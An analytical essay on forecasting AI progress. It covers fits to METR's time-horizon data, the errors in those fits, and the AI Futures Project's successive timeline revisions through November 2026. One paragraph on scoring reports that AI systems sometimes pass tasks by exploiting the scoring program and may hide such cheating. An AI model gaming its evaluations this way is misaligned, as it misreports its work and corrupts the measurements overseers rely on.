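In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's public data on 15 frontier models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best fit puts the inflection on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. They argue that the data therefore support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They say they aim only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and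 they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

The date depends heavily on how they measured error. They minimised the squared error in raw minutes, whereas METR minimises it in the logarithm of minutes. If a curve puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10 percent below the 173 minutes METR measured, the error is 17 minutes and its square is about 300. If the curve puts the original GPT-4 at half its measured 5.4 minutes, the proportional error is much larger, but the squared error is only about 7. GPT-2, at 2 seconds, has almost no influence. The fit in minutes therefore mostly reflects the models of 2025, whose horizons rose by similar numbers of minutes from one release to the next. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection, so the fit places the inflection among those models. On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional errors count equally, so the years of steady doubling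 before 2025 weigh much more.

Ge and colleagues also tested each curve only on the data they had used to fit it. Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these errors give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because their procedure chose the curve with the smallest error in minutes and METR's did not. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two.

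Later measurements provide a better test, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection. In METR's data on the original tasks, o3 (April 2025) is at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) is at 109. A curve that typically misses by 5 minutes must therefore be close to 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not in their list of models, exceeded that with 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its uncertainty range of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to prove much.

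The 2026 models are much further above the logistic curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 is at about 12 hours, or just over 7 on the private tasks alone, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, is at 16 hours or more. Part of the difference comes from the new set of tasks, which raised the values of some 2025 models, including GPT-5's by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over 5 hours, still well below Mythos Preview. The logistic curve with a mid-2025 inflection has therefore failed as a forecast. A logistic curve with a later inflection and a higher ceiling would also fit the newer data, so this failure is not evidence that growth will never level off.

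### Base abilities and reasoning abilities

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with a reason for expecting a plateau. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two parts. One is the ability of the base model, which grows with its size and training data. The other is the gain from training models to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in September 2024. In symbols,

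horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not use reasoning. When both parts follow logistic curves, the fit places the inflection of the base part on 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked steadily exponential because reasoning took over just as progress in base models was slowing.

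The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and the growth rate of a logistic curve always falls. A product of any fixed number of logistic curves therefore starts out exponential and then slows as one factor after another approaches its ceiling. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for inflections at equal intervals. Exponential growth can continue at a steady rate only if new factors keep joining the product. Ge and colleagues read METR's extrapolation as a prediction that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving. They acknowledge that the fit cannot show whether this will happen.

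In their comparison, the two-part model and METR's exponential give similar values until about July 2026 and then diverge. At METR's long-run rate, the 173-minute time horizon of November 2025 would have reached only about six hours by July. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February, even on the private tasks alone. Both models were too low, so this result doesn't help show which one better forecasts the years after 2026.

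The two-part model uses six adjustable numbers to fit 15 data points, and its assumption that the parts multiply is untested. In practice, it is useful because it draws attention to the components. A forecaster who knew that gains from reasoning were running out would have reason to expect a slowdown before any curve fitted to the total could show it.

### Telling a change of slope from noise

The faster rates since 2023 and 2024 could reflect a real change of slope or a few strong models near the end of the series. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a thousand). They took this as a sign that progress might have sped up, but the models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of 172 days on METR's longer tasks, within the margin of error of the long-run 207 days. They called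 for a change-point analysis, which tests whether two lines that meet at some date fit the data significantly better than one.

Such a test has to account for the analyst having searched for the date of the break. A random walk with constant drift will contain stretches that happen to be steep, so an analyst who tries every starting month and keeps the most striking one will often find an apparent break where none exists. January 2023 and January 2024 are less suspicious choices because calendar years are natural dividing lines, but analysts chose them after seeing that recent models were doing well.

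On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period (margin 162 to 223) and 165 days since 2023 (129 to 211). These margins overlap so much that one slope could account for both. On the version 1.1 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days (107 to 161), and its margin lies just below the one for the whole period. The case for a change of slope therefore became much stronger when METR changed the tasks, although the lists of models were largely the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the line, fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, near its end, rose, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different underlying trend.

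These margins also leave out the error that comes from using a small number of models. METR calculates them by resampling tasks and runs, so they indicate only how much the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks. Version 1.1 covers just 11 models that were the best of their time. METR also did not run the new tasks on models from before 2023, so its long-run figure joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new estimates for later models.

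Epoch AI found that progress on its Capabilities Index also sped up after April 2024, which makes it more likely that the acceleration is real. The two series cover largely the same AI systems, so an unusually good run of releases would lift both. But a change in METR's tasks could not have caused the acceleration in Epoch AI's index.

More data would normally show which growth rate is right, but METR's measurements become unreliable before the faster and slower rates produce clearly different results. Starting from the same level, doubling times of 89 and 131 days take about nine months to produce horizons that differ by a factor of two, and those of 131 and 196 days take about 13 months. From a start of 320 minutes, nine months of growth leads to a horizon of about 46 hours with the 89-day doubling time and 23 hours with the 131-day one, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.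 Because the models share much of their error, a series of several releases could distinguish the rates somewhat sooner.

### Too few long tasks

By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeeded on almost all of it. The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than about 30 hours. METR had usable human timings for only five of the 31.

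With so few tasks, a handful of results can move a frontier model's horizon by hours. The gap between 12 hours and 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of its attempts at these tasks, compared with 0 to 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply very good at optimisation problems, and cites the case as an example of how noisy the measure is.

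Errors in the task lengths also matter. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human timings lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are disproportionately likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

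Errors that vary with task length also change the slope. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes that uses annotators' estimates instead of measured times. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on it, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated the easiest fixes. Four fixes they had estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's programmers 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the short tasks made the older, weaker models look worse than they were, so progress looked faster.

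The shape of the curve that converts success rates into a horizon can affect the estimate in unexpected ways. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve of success against task length can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50 percent point to longer tasks. METR tested this by recalculating the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Across a range of reasonable curves, the estimates for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5.

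The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. METR's software had included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The doubling times in the January table predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short. The effect is small, because the largest cut METR reports for a recent model is 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling.

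Larger errors in the latest values matter most for trends measured over short periods. Suppose the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were half of METR's 320 minutes, near the bottom of the margin of error. There would then be about 12 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 13, and the average doubling time over the whole period would be 8 percent longer. Between GPT-4o, at 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, there would be five doublings instead of six, and the average doubling time would be 20 percent longer. The recent trend, which would reveal an acceleration, is therefore also the most affected by errors in the longest horizons.

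Scoring also requires human judgment when a model may have cheated. An AI system sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious ones. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to exploit. When a model's horizon depends on a few long tasks, the scoring of a few runs can change it noticeably. A change in how often models cheat, or how well they hide it, could look like a change in the rate of progress.

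### Whether the scale makes the trend look straight

METR's method does not guarantee a straight line. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that once METR assumes a logistic relation between task length and success, a model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. The argument is partly right, because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length, so each additional long task that a model solves multiplies its horizon by a roughly similar factor. But the line is straight against time only if successive models solve additional tasks at a steady pace, and horizons would stop growing if models stopped improving.

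Nguyen and Fithian, who found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of task length, explain more precisely what the straight line measures. Besides task difficulties, their model gives each AI system an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's scale, the two series were almost identical, sharing 99.6 percent of their variation. METR's published values, which assume that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length, therefore follow general ability on these tasks more closely than they follow task length as Nguyen and Fithian estimate it.

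The steady growth in METR's chart is therefore not just a product of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The doubtful step is converting ability back into task length beyond the longest tasks anyone has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly with the logarithm of task length past 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, a steady rise in ability would carry AI systems quickly from two-day tasks to two-month ones. If difficulty starts rising faster, the same rise in ability would look like a plateau. In either case the time horizon would break from its trend without any change in underlying progress, and forecasters could not predict the break by choosing a different curve or starting year for data from the present tasks.

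## From a measured trend to the date of a distant milestone

To estimate when a distant milestone will be reached, forecasters have to extrapolate the time horizon far past 30 hours, even though the scale is doubtful there. They combine four inputs: the measure's present level, its growth rate, the level they think the milestone requires, and an allowance for whatever the measure leaves out. The AI Futures Project has published calculations of this kind since April 2025 and explained most of its revisions, so readers can usually see which input changed the date.

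### A worked example

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Suppose a milestone needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 167 times as long, or about 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives about 30 months after the release, in mid-2028. If each takes seven months, which is close to METR's long-run rate, it arrives after about 52 months, in mid-2030.

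| Assumption | Doublings left | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month needed | 3.8 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| One work-year needed | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| One work-year, starting from 7 hours | 8.2 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| Three work-years needed | 9.0 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |
| One work-year at 80 percent reliability | 9.7 | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 |
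| Ten work-years needed | 10.7 | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |

The third row uses only METR's private tasks, and the fifth assumes that the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent one. Requiring three work-years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, which take six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower. But forecasters disagree about the required level by much more than a factor of three. Going from one work-month to ten work-years takes almost seven doublings, or more than two years even at the faster rate.

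### Which links are measured

METR measures the present level. The growth rate also comes from data, but the forecaster chooses which years to fit and must assume the rate will last. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already run. By that rule, a trend measured since 2019 supports forecasts into the early 2030s but not much further.

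The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the *automated coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That criterion is reasonably clear, but no one has measured how long a time horizon AI would need to meet it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, wondered in December 2025 whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings.

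The allowance is also a judgment, and it can be large. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, ran the project's model with his own settings and got a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He then added a year and a half, moving his forecast to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and omitted a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo used the same model and kept the median it gave him, but widened the range on both sides.

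### Two methods in April 2025

The AI Futures Project's first model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The model forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the two methods behind the forecast.

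*Time-horizon extension* adds to the four-link chain. The forecasters started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave 45 percent of the weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, and they shortened the time to the milestone further to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research. One forecaster set the horizon required for the milestone at a month and a half, while Lifland set it at ten years, a difference of more than six doublings.

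*Benchmarks-and-gaps* began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI systems would reach the top of its scale, then how much longer it would take to build one that could handle real work at the best AI company. This method makes the fourth link explicit, because the forecaster has to consider the gaps between the benchmark and real work and estimate how long they will take to close. But nobody has a measured trend for those gaps, so more of the answer is guesswork.

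With Lifland's settings, the first method originally gave a median of August 2027, and the second gave December 2028. His own forecast was 2030, later than both, because he suspected the models had faults he had not found. Kokotajlo's own forecast was 2028.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mostly at time-horizon extension. The AI Futures Project rejected most of it but accepted several corrections, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

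titotal objected first to the superexponential curve, arguing that the forecasters had given it too much weight with too little reason. The project conceded that one of its arguments was wrong and that the others were underdeveloped. It nevertheless concluded that 45 percent had been too low, for two reasons. One is the argument, made earlier by Kwa and colleagues, that a system able to do tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The other concerns skills. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks draws mostly on a general ability to manage long projects, whereas going from one minute to two does not. Because long tasks have more of their skills in common, a system that learns to do some of them should soon manage others.

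The argument from infinite horizons is sound under the project's definition of a task's length as the time people need to do it. If length meant intrinsic difficulty, some tasks would always remain out of reach. But the argument does not determine the timing or justify a figure of 10 percent. The argument from shared skills is relevant to timing, but it is a conjecture about tasks far longer than any METR has tested. The choice of curve strongly affects the forecast. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve in the next model with an exponential one in December 2025 and kept his other settings, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

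titotal's next objection was that the curve makes the starting level almost irrelevant. With the project's settings, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months. Growth from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 37 months. Starting from one second, a level 900 times lower, takes 42 months. On an exponential curve with the same doubling time, the lower start would add 44 months instead of five. One could answer that a system with a one-second horizon would hardly have shown the same growth rate, so no sensible forecaster would change the starting level alone. That is a fair defence of the settings, but it leaves the practical problem in place. The best-measured link in the chain had little influence on the date, and the 10 percent, which no one had measured, had a great deal.

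As part of the critique, titotal also ran the model backwards. This hindcast matched neither past time horizons nor any plausible history of how much AI had sped up research. The project traced most of the mismatch to a bug in the code that interpolated the research speed-up. Fixing the bug made the speed-up look much more reasonable and brought the superexponential curve closer to past horizons, but it made the exponential curve fit them worse. The project admitted that it had been lucky, since it had not tested the model on past data before publication. It also cautioned against putting too much weight on a hindcast of a single noisy series. For the same reason, the improved fit is weak evidence for the superexponential curve.

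Fixing this bug alone moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and a few of the project's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

titotal and the project also disagreed more broadly about whether anyone should act on such models. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a successful test against data first, declined to offer a rival forecast, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The project replied that people cannot avoid decisions that depend on the date, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. Both can be right, because the best available model may still be too weak to single out a year. The reply does not refute titotal's main point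 that the precise dates came from an untested curve and from settings the forecasters had chosen by judgment. The claim that a very early date was a serious possibility also still holds, since the corrected model still gave it a probability of about 30 percent.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods. It measures progress by *effective compute* instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster estimates how METR's time horizon relates to effective compute and judges what horizon an automated coder needs. Together, these determine how much effective compute is required. The model then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level, given growth in its computing power and staff and help from its own AI systems. Running the simulation many times with different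 settings produces a range of dates.

Relating time horizon to effective compute separates causes that a simple trend over time combines. If investment or chip production slows, effective compute grows more slowly and the milestone moves back, even if the relation between effective compute and time horizon stays the same. Help from AI systems speeds up that growth and brings the milestone forward. The forecaster has to choose more settings, though, and the project acknowledges that only some of them are based on data.

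With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon method had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The project attributes the five-year difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
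| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from observing that 80 percent horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied. The first row combines two corrections. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. It had also estimated a much larger speed-up from AI systems short of a superhuman coder than the new model does, partly because of a bug. A jump of this size in a forecast therefore gives almost no information about AI systems in 2025.

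Kokotajlo also considered whether the faster growth in METR's series since 2024 was the start of superexponential growth. He leaned against this because progress on other benchmarks, where he expected no such growth, had sped up as well. He thought it more likely that companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at a pace they could not sustain. He therefore thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

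### What moved the medians in April 2026

Three months later the project's forecasts moved the other way. In its update of April 2026 it reported these changes for the automated coder:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier median | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Present doubling time | 5.5 months, now 4 | 5.5 months, now 4.5 |
| Required 80 percent horizon | 3 years, now 1 year | no change reported |
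| New median | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The new data were METR's enlarged set of tasks and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Their results and a fresh look at older ones led both forecasters to assume a shorter doubling time. METR's revision of its tasks had itself steepened the trend, so part of the change came from the revision rather than the new models.

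Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change was a judgment, and no measurement linked that model's performance to what an automated coder would need.

A simple exponential calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. It starts from an 80 percent horizon of 2.4 hours, a fifth of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Reaching three work-years then takes 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at the old doubling time and 45 at Kokotajlo's new one. Also lowering the requirement to one work-year shortens the wait to 39 months. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for 17 of the 23 months saved, and the lower requirement for six. The project's own model, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, gives shorter waits and could attribute the savings differently.

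Lifland's median moved by at least as much, without any reported change in the requirement. His milestone was more doublings away, so saving a month on each one brings the date forward by more. The AI Futures Project also mentions evidence from outside the chain, such as the revenue of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, which had passed an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

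### Three anchors instead of one

By August 2026, the project was dissatisfied with relying on the time horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of this approach. First, it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Second, people disagree so strongly about superexponential growth that their dates can differ vastly. Both had been weak points in the model that titotal criticized. The forecasters added two other anchors, which are quantities that can be extrapolated to the milestone instead of the time horizon.

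Their favourite is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at a leading company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extend the excess over 1. If U is the present uplift, U* the uplift at the milestone and d the doubling time of the excess, the wait is

d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays it by only three and a half months. Disagreement about the required time horizon, by contrast, could shift the date by years.

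The present level of uplift is much less certain than the present time horizon. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees in Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, though they may well overestimate. The excess over 1 therefore ranges from 0.04 to 3, a gap of more than six doublings, which is about as wide as the gap between the required horizons in the April 2025 model. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, a present uplift of 4 brings the milestone forward to about September 2027, and one of 1.2 pushes it back to the spring of 2029.

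The growth rate comes from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, deferring to colleagues who sensed slower growth. The comparison between the surveys is also unreliable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean.

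Revenue is the third anchor. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extended that relation and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue would keep growing tenfold a year if the index kept rising at its recent pace of 15 points a year, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and the share of computing power that a company devotes to customers, and the revenue needed for the milestone is another guess.

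All three anchors gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo, because he had guessed the settings without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement helps guard against an error in a single anchor. If he had badly misjudged the required time horizon, for example, the uplift and revenue calculations would not have contained that error. But the anchors are far from independent. One person chose the settings for all three, the data describe the same few companies, and the same model of computing power and research turns each anchor into a date. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift settings.

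Brendan Halstead, who first published his own forecasts in this update, explicitly allowed for such shared errors. The model gave him a 70 percent probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. All the forecasts from August onwards also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown could delay the milestone without proving the forecasts wrong.

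### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months after the anchors had agreed, the project revised its dates again. On 5 November METR published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of work there by four of its researchers. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that scores on an internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), at about 29 points a year compared with about 15. METR guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration.

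Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is about 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9. In their August forecasts, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Either METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong about the present even though the three anchors that relied on it had agreed on a date.

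The new headline forecast is for a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029 and that Lifland's median had been about 2030. In the project's model, a superhuman researcher must also be an automated coder, so the new forecast implies an automated coder by 2027 too. In April, Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

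Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways, most of which gave 2027. Extending the recent growth in AI systems' *research taste*, their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic reports for its own research tasks gives late 2027, while self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027. This last result deserves the least trust, because it comes from the small fraction of runs that matched an outcome that was improbable under the model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They are still unsure why the model went wrong.

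The new dates are close to August 2027, the date the original, uncorrected model gave. This shows that correcting a model's known mistakes can fail to bring its date closer to the truth if other parts of the model are wrong in the opposite direction. It does not mean the original calculation was sound, since that calculation contained errors and concerned a different milestone.

The evidence behind the revision is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. 凤凰网 notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace when it varied its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, and that the 80 percent share is a subjective guess. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would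 also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Only the unreleased models rule this out, and few outsiders can examine them.

Reaching one milestone also doesn't establish when the next will arrive. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect more general AI to take a long time often think that progress in other fields depends on collecting data from them, and faster AI research at Anthropic is not evidence against that view.

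Even the present time horizon, which METR measures, depends heavily on the kind of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. He finds that on real research work inside OpenAI, the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy to check. The two claims are compatible because they concern different work. A horizon of years on easily checked tasks would already exceed the one work-year in the example above, yet the Redwood Research author still puts the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30 percent.

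## What forecasts at different distances must agree on

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, sometimes by years at a time. The rules of probability limit which revisions can be reasonable, because they tie a person's long-term forecasts to their near-term ones. Anyone whose forecasts break these rules has made a mistake, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong by relying on the wrong trend.

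### Long-term forecasts as averages

A long-term probability must equal the average of the values it would take under each near-term outcome, weighted by how likely those outcomes are. For a distant milestone L and a test that AI systems will either pass or fail next year,

P(L) = P(pass) × P(L | pass) + P(fail) × P(L | fail),

where P(L | pass) is the probability of the milestone given a pass. Suppose someone thinks a pass has an even chance, and would give the milestone 60 percent after a pass and 20 percent after a failure. They have to give it 40 percent today. If they say 30 percent, at least one of their four numbers is wrong.

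A test of this kind is a *signpost* if its result would noticeably shift the long-term forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to a fast world, in which AI progress is rapid for the next decade, and 0.7 to a slow one. She thinks an AI system will pass a certain benchmark next year with probability 0.9 in the fast world and 0.4 in the slow one. Her overall probability of a pass is

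0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55.

The fast world contributes 0.27 of that 0.55, so after a pass she should give it a probability of 0.27/0.55, or 0.49. A failure has probability 0.45, of which the fast world contributes 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so after a failure she should give it 0.03/0.45, or 0.07. Averaging these two values, weighted by the probabilities of a pass and a failure, gives 0.27 + 0.03, which is the 0.3 she started with.

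The effect on a distant milestone is smaller. Suppose AI completes a year-long project by 2035 with probability 0.8 in the fast world and 0.2 in the slow one. The forecaster's probability for that milestone is 0.38 today, and would rise to 0.49 after a pass or fall to 0.24 after a failure. These are changes of 11 and 14 percentage points, compared with 19 and 23 for the probability of the fast world. The milestone's probability changes less because the milestone would still be uncertain even if the forecaster knew which world it was.

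A signpost is informative only if its result depends strongly on whether the world is fast or slow. If developers train their systems specifically for the benchmark, the probability of a pass might be 0.8 even in the slow world. A pass would then raise the probability of the fast world only from 0.30 to 0.33.

### How risk adds up over the years

Forecasts for different dates must also fit together. If an event has probability f in each year and the years are independent, the probability that it doesn't happen for T years is (1 − f)^T. The probability that it happens at least once is therefore

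1 − (1 − f)^T.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the example of a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4 percent over a century. They describe two tempting but wrong shortcuts: adding the yearly chances, which gives 100 percent, and averaging them, which gives 1 percent.

Someone can give an event a 20 percent chance within five years and a 25 percent chance within 25 years without contradiction. By the same formula, however, the first figure corresponds to a yearly chance of about 4.4 percent, and the second leaves only about 0.3 percent a year for the remaining 20 years. The forecaster needs a reason to expect the yearly chance to fall to less than a tenth of its initial level. Without one, they have probably not thought about the longer period.

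A constant yearly chance is seldom realistic for AI milestones, because each year of progress brings the milestone closer. When the chance varies, the probability that the milestone arrives within a given period is one minus the product of the yearly chances that it doesn't. If the chances over five years are 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, each assuming the milestone hasn't arrived earlier, the probability that it arrives within those five years is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80), or 43 percent.

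Uncertainty about the yearly rate also changes the total risk. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the risk over a century is 9.5 percent in one case and 85 percent in the other, which averages to 47 percent instead of the 63 percent implied by a known rate of 1 percent. For the forecaster, the years are no longer independent, because each year without the event is evidence for the lower rate. After 50 such years, her estimate for the next year should have fallen from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

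### Why forecasts can jump but should not drift

The averaging rule applies to every piece of news a forecaster might receive. Her forecast tomorrow will be the right probability given tomorrow's news, so today's forecast must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. If she expects, on balance, to raise her forecast next month, she has a reason to raise it now.

This rules out a predictable drift on average, but a forecast can still move slowly in one direction most of the time. If an event has a constant 1 percent chance of happening each year, the forecast that it will happen within the coming century starts at 63.4 percent. If it doesn't happen in the first year, the forecast for the remaining 99 years is 63.0 percent. The forecast therefore falls slightly in 99 cases out of 100 and jumps to 100 percent in the other, so the average change is zero.

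A coherent forecast can therefore change abruptly, provided that the news behind a large jump was unlikely. Today's forecast must equal the average of the values it might take later, weighted by their chances, so the chance that a probability p will rise to a higher value r is at most p/r. A forecast of 5 percent, for example, can have at most a 10 percent chance of rising to 50 percent. If the chance were 20 percent, those cases alone would bring the average to at least 10 percent.

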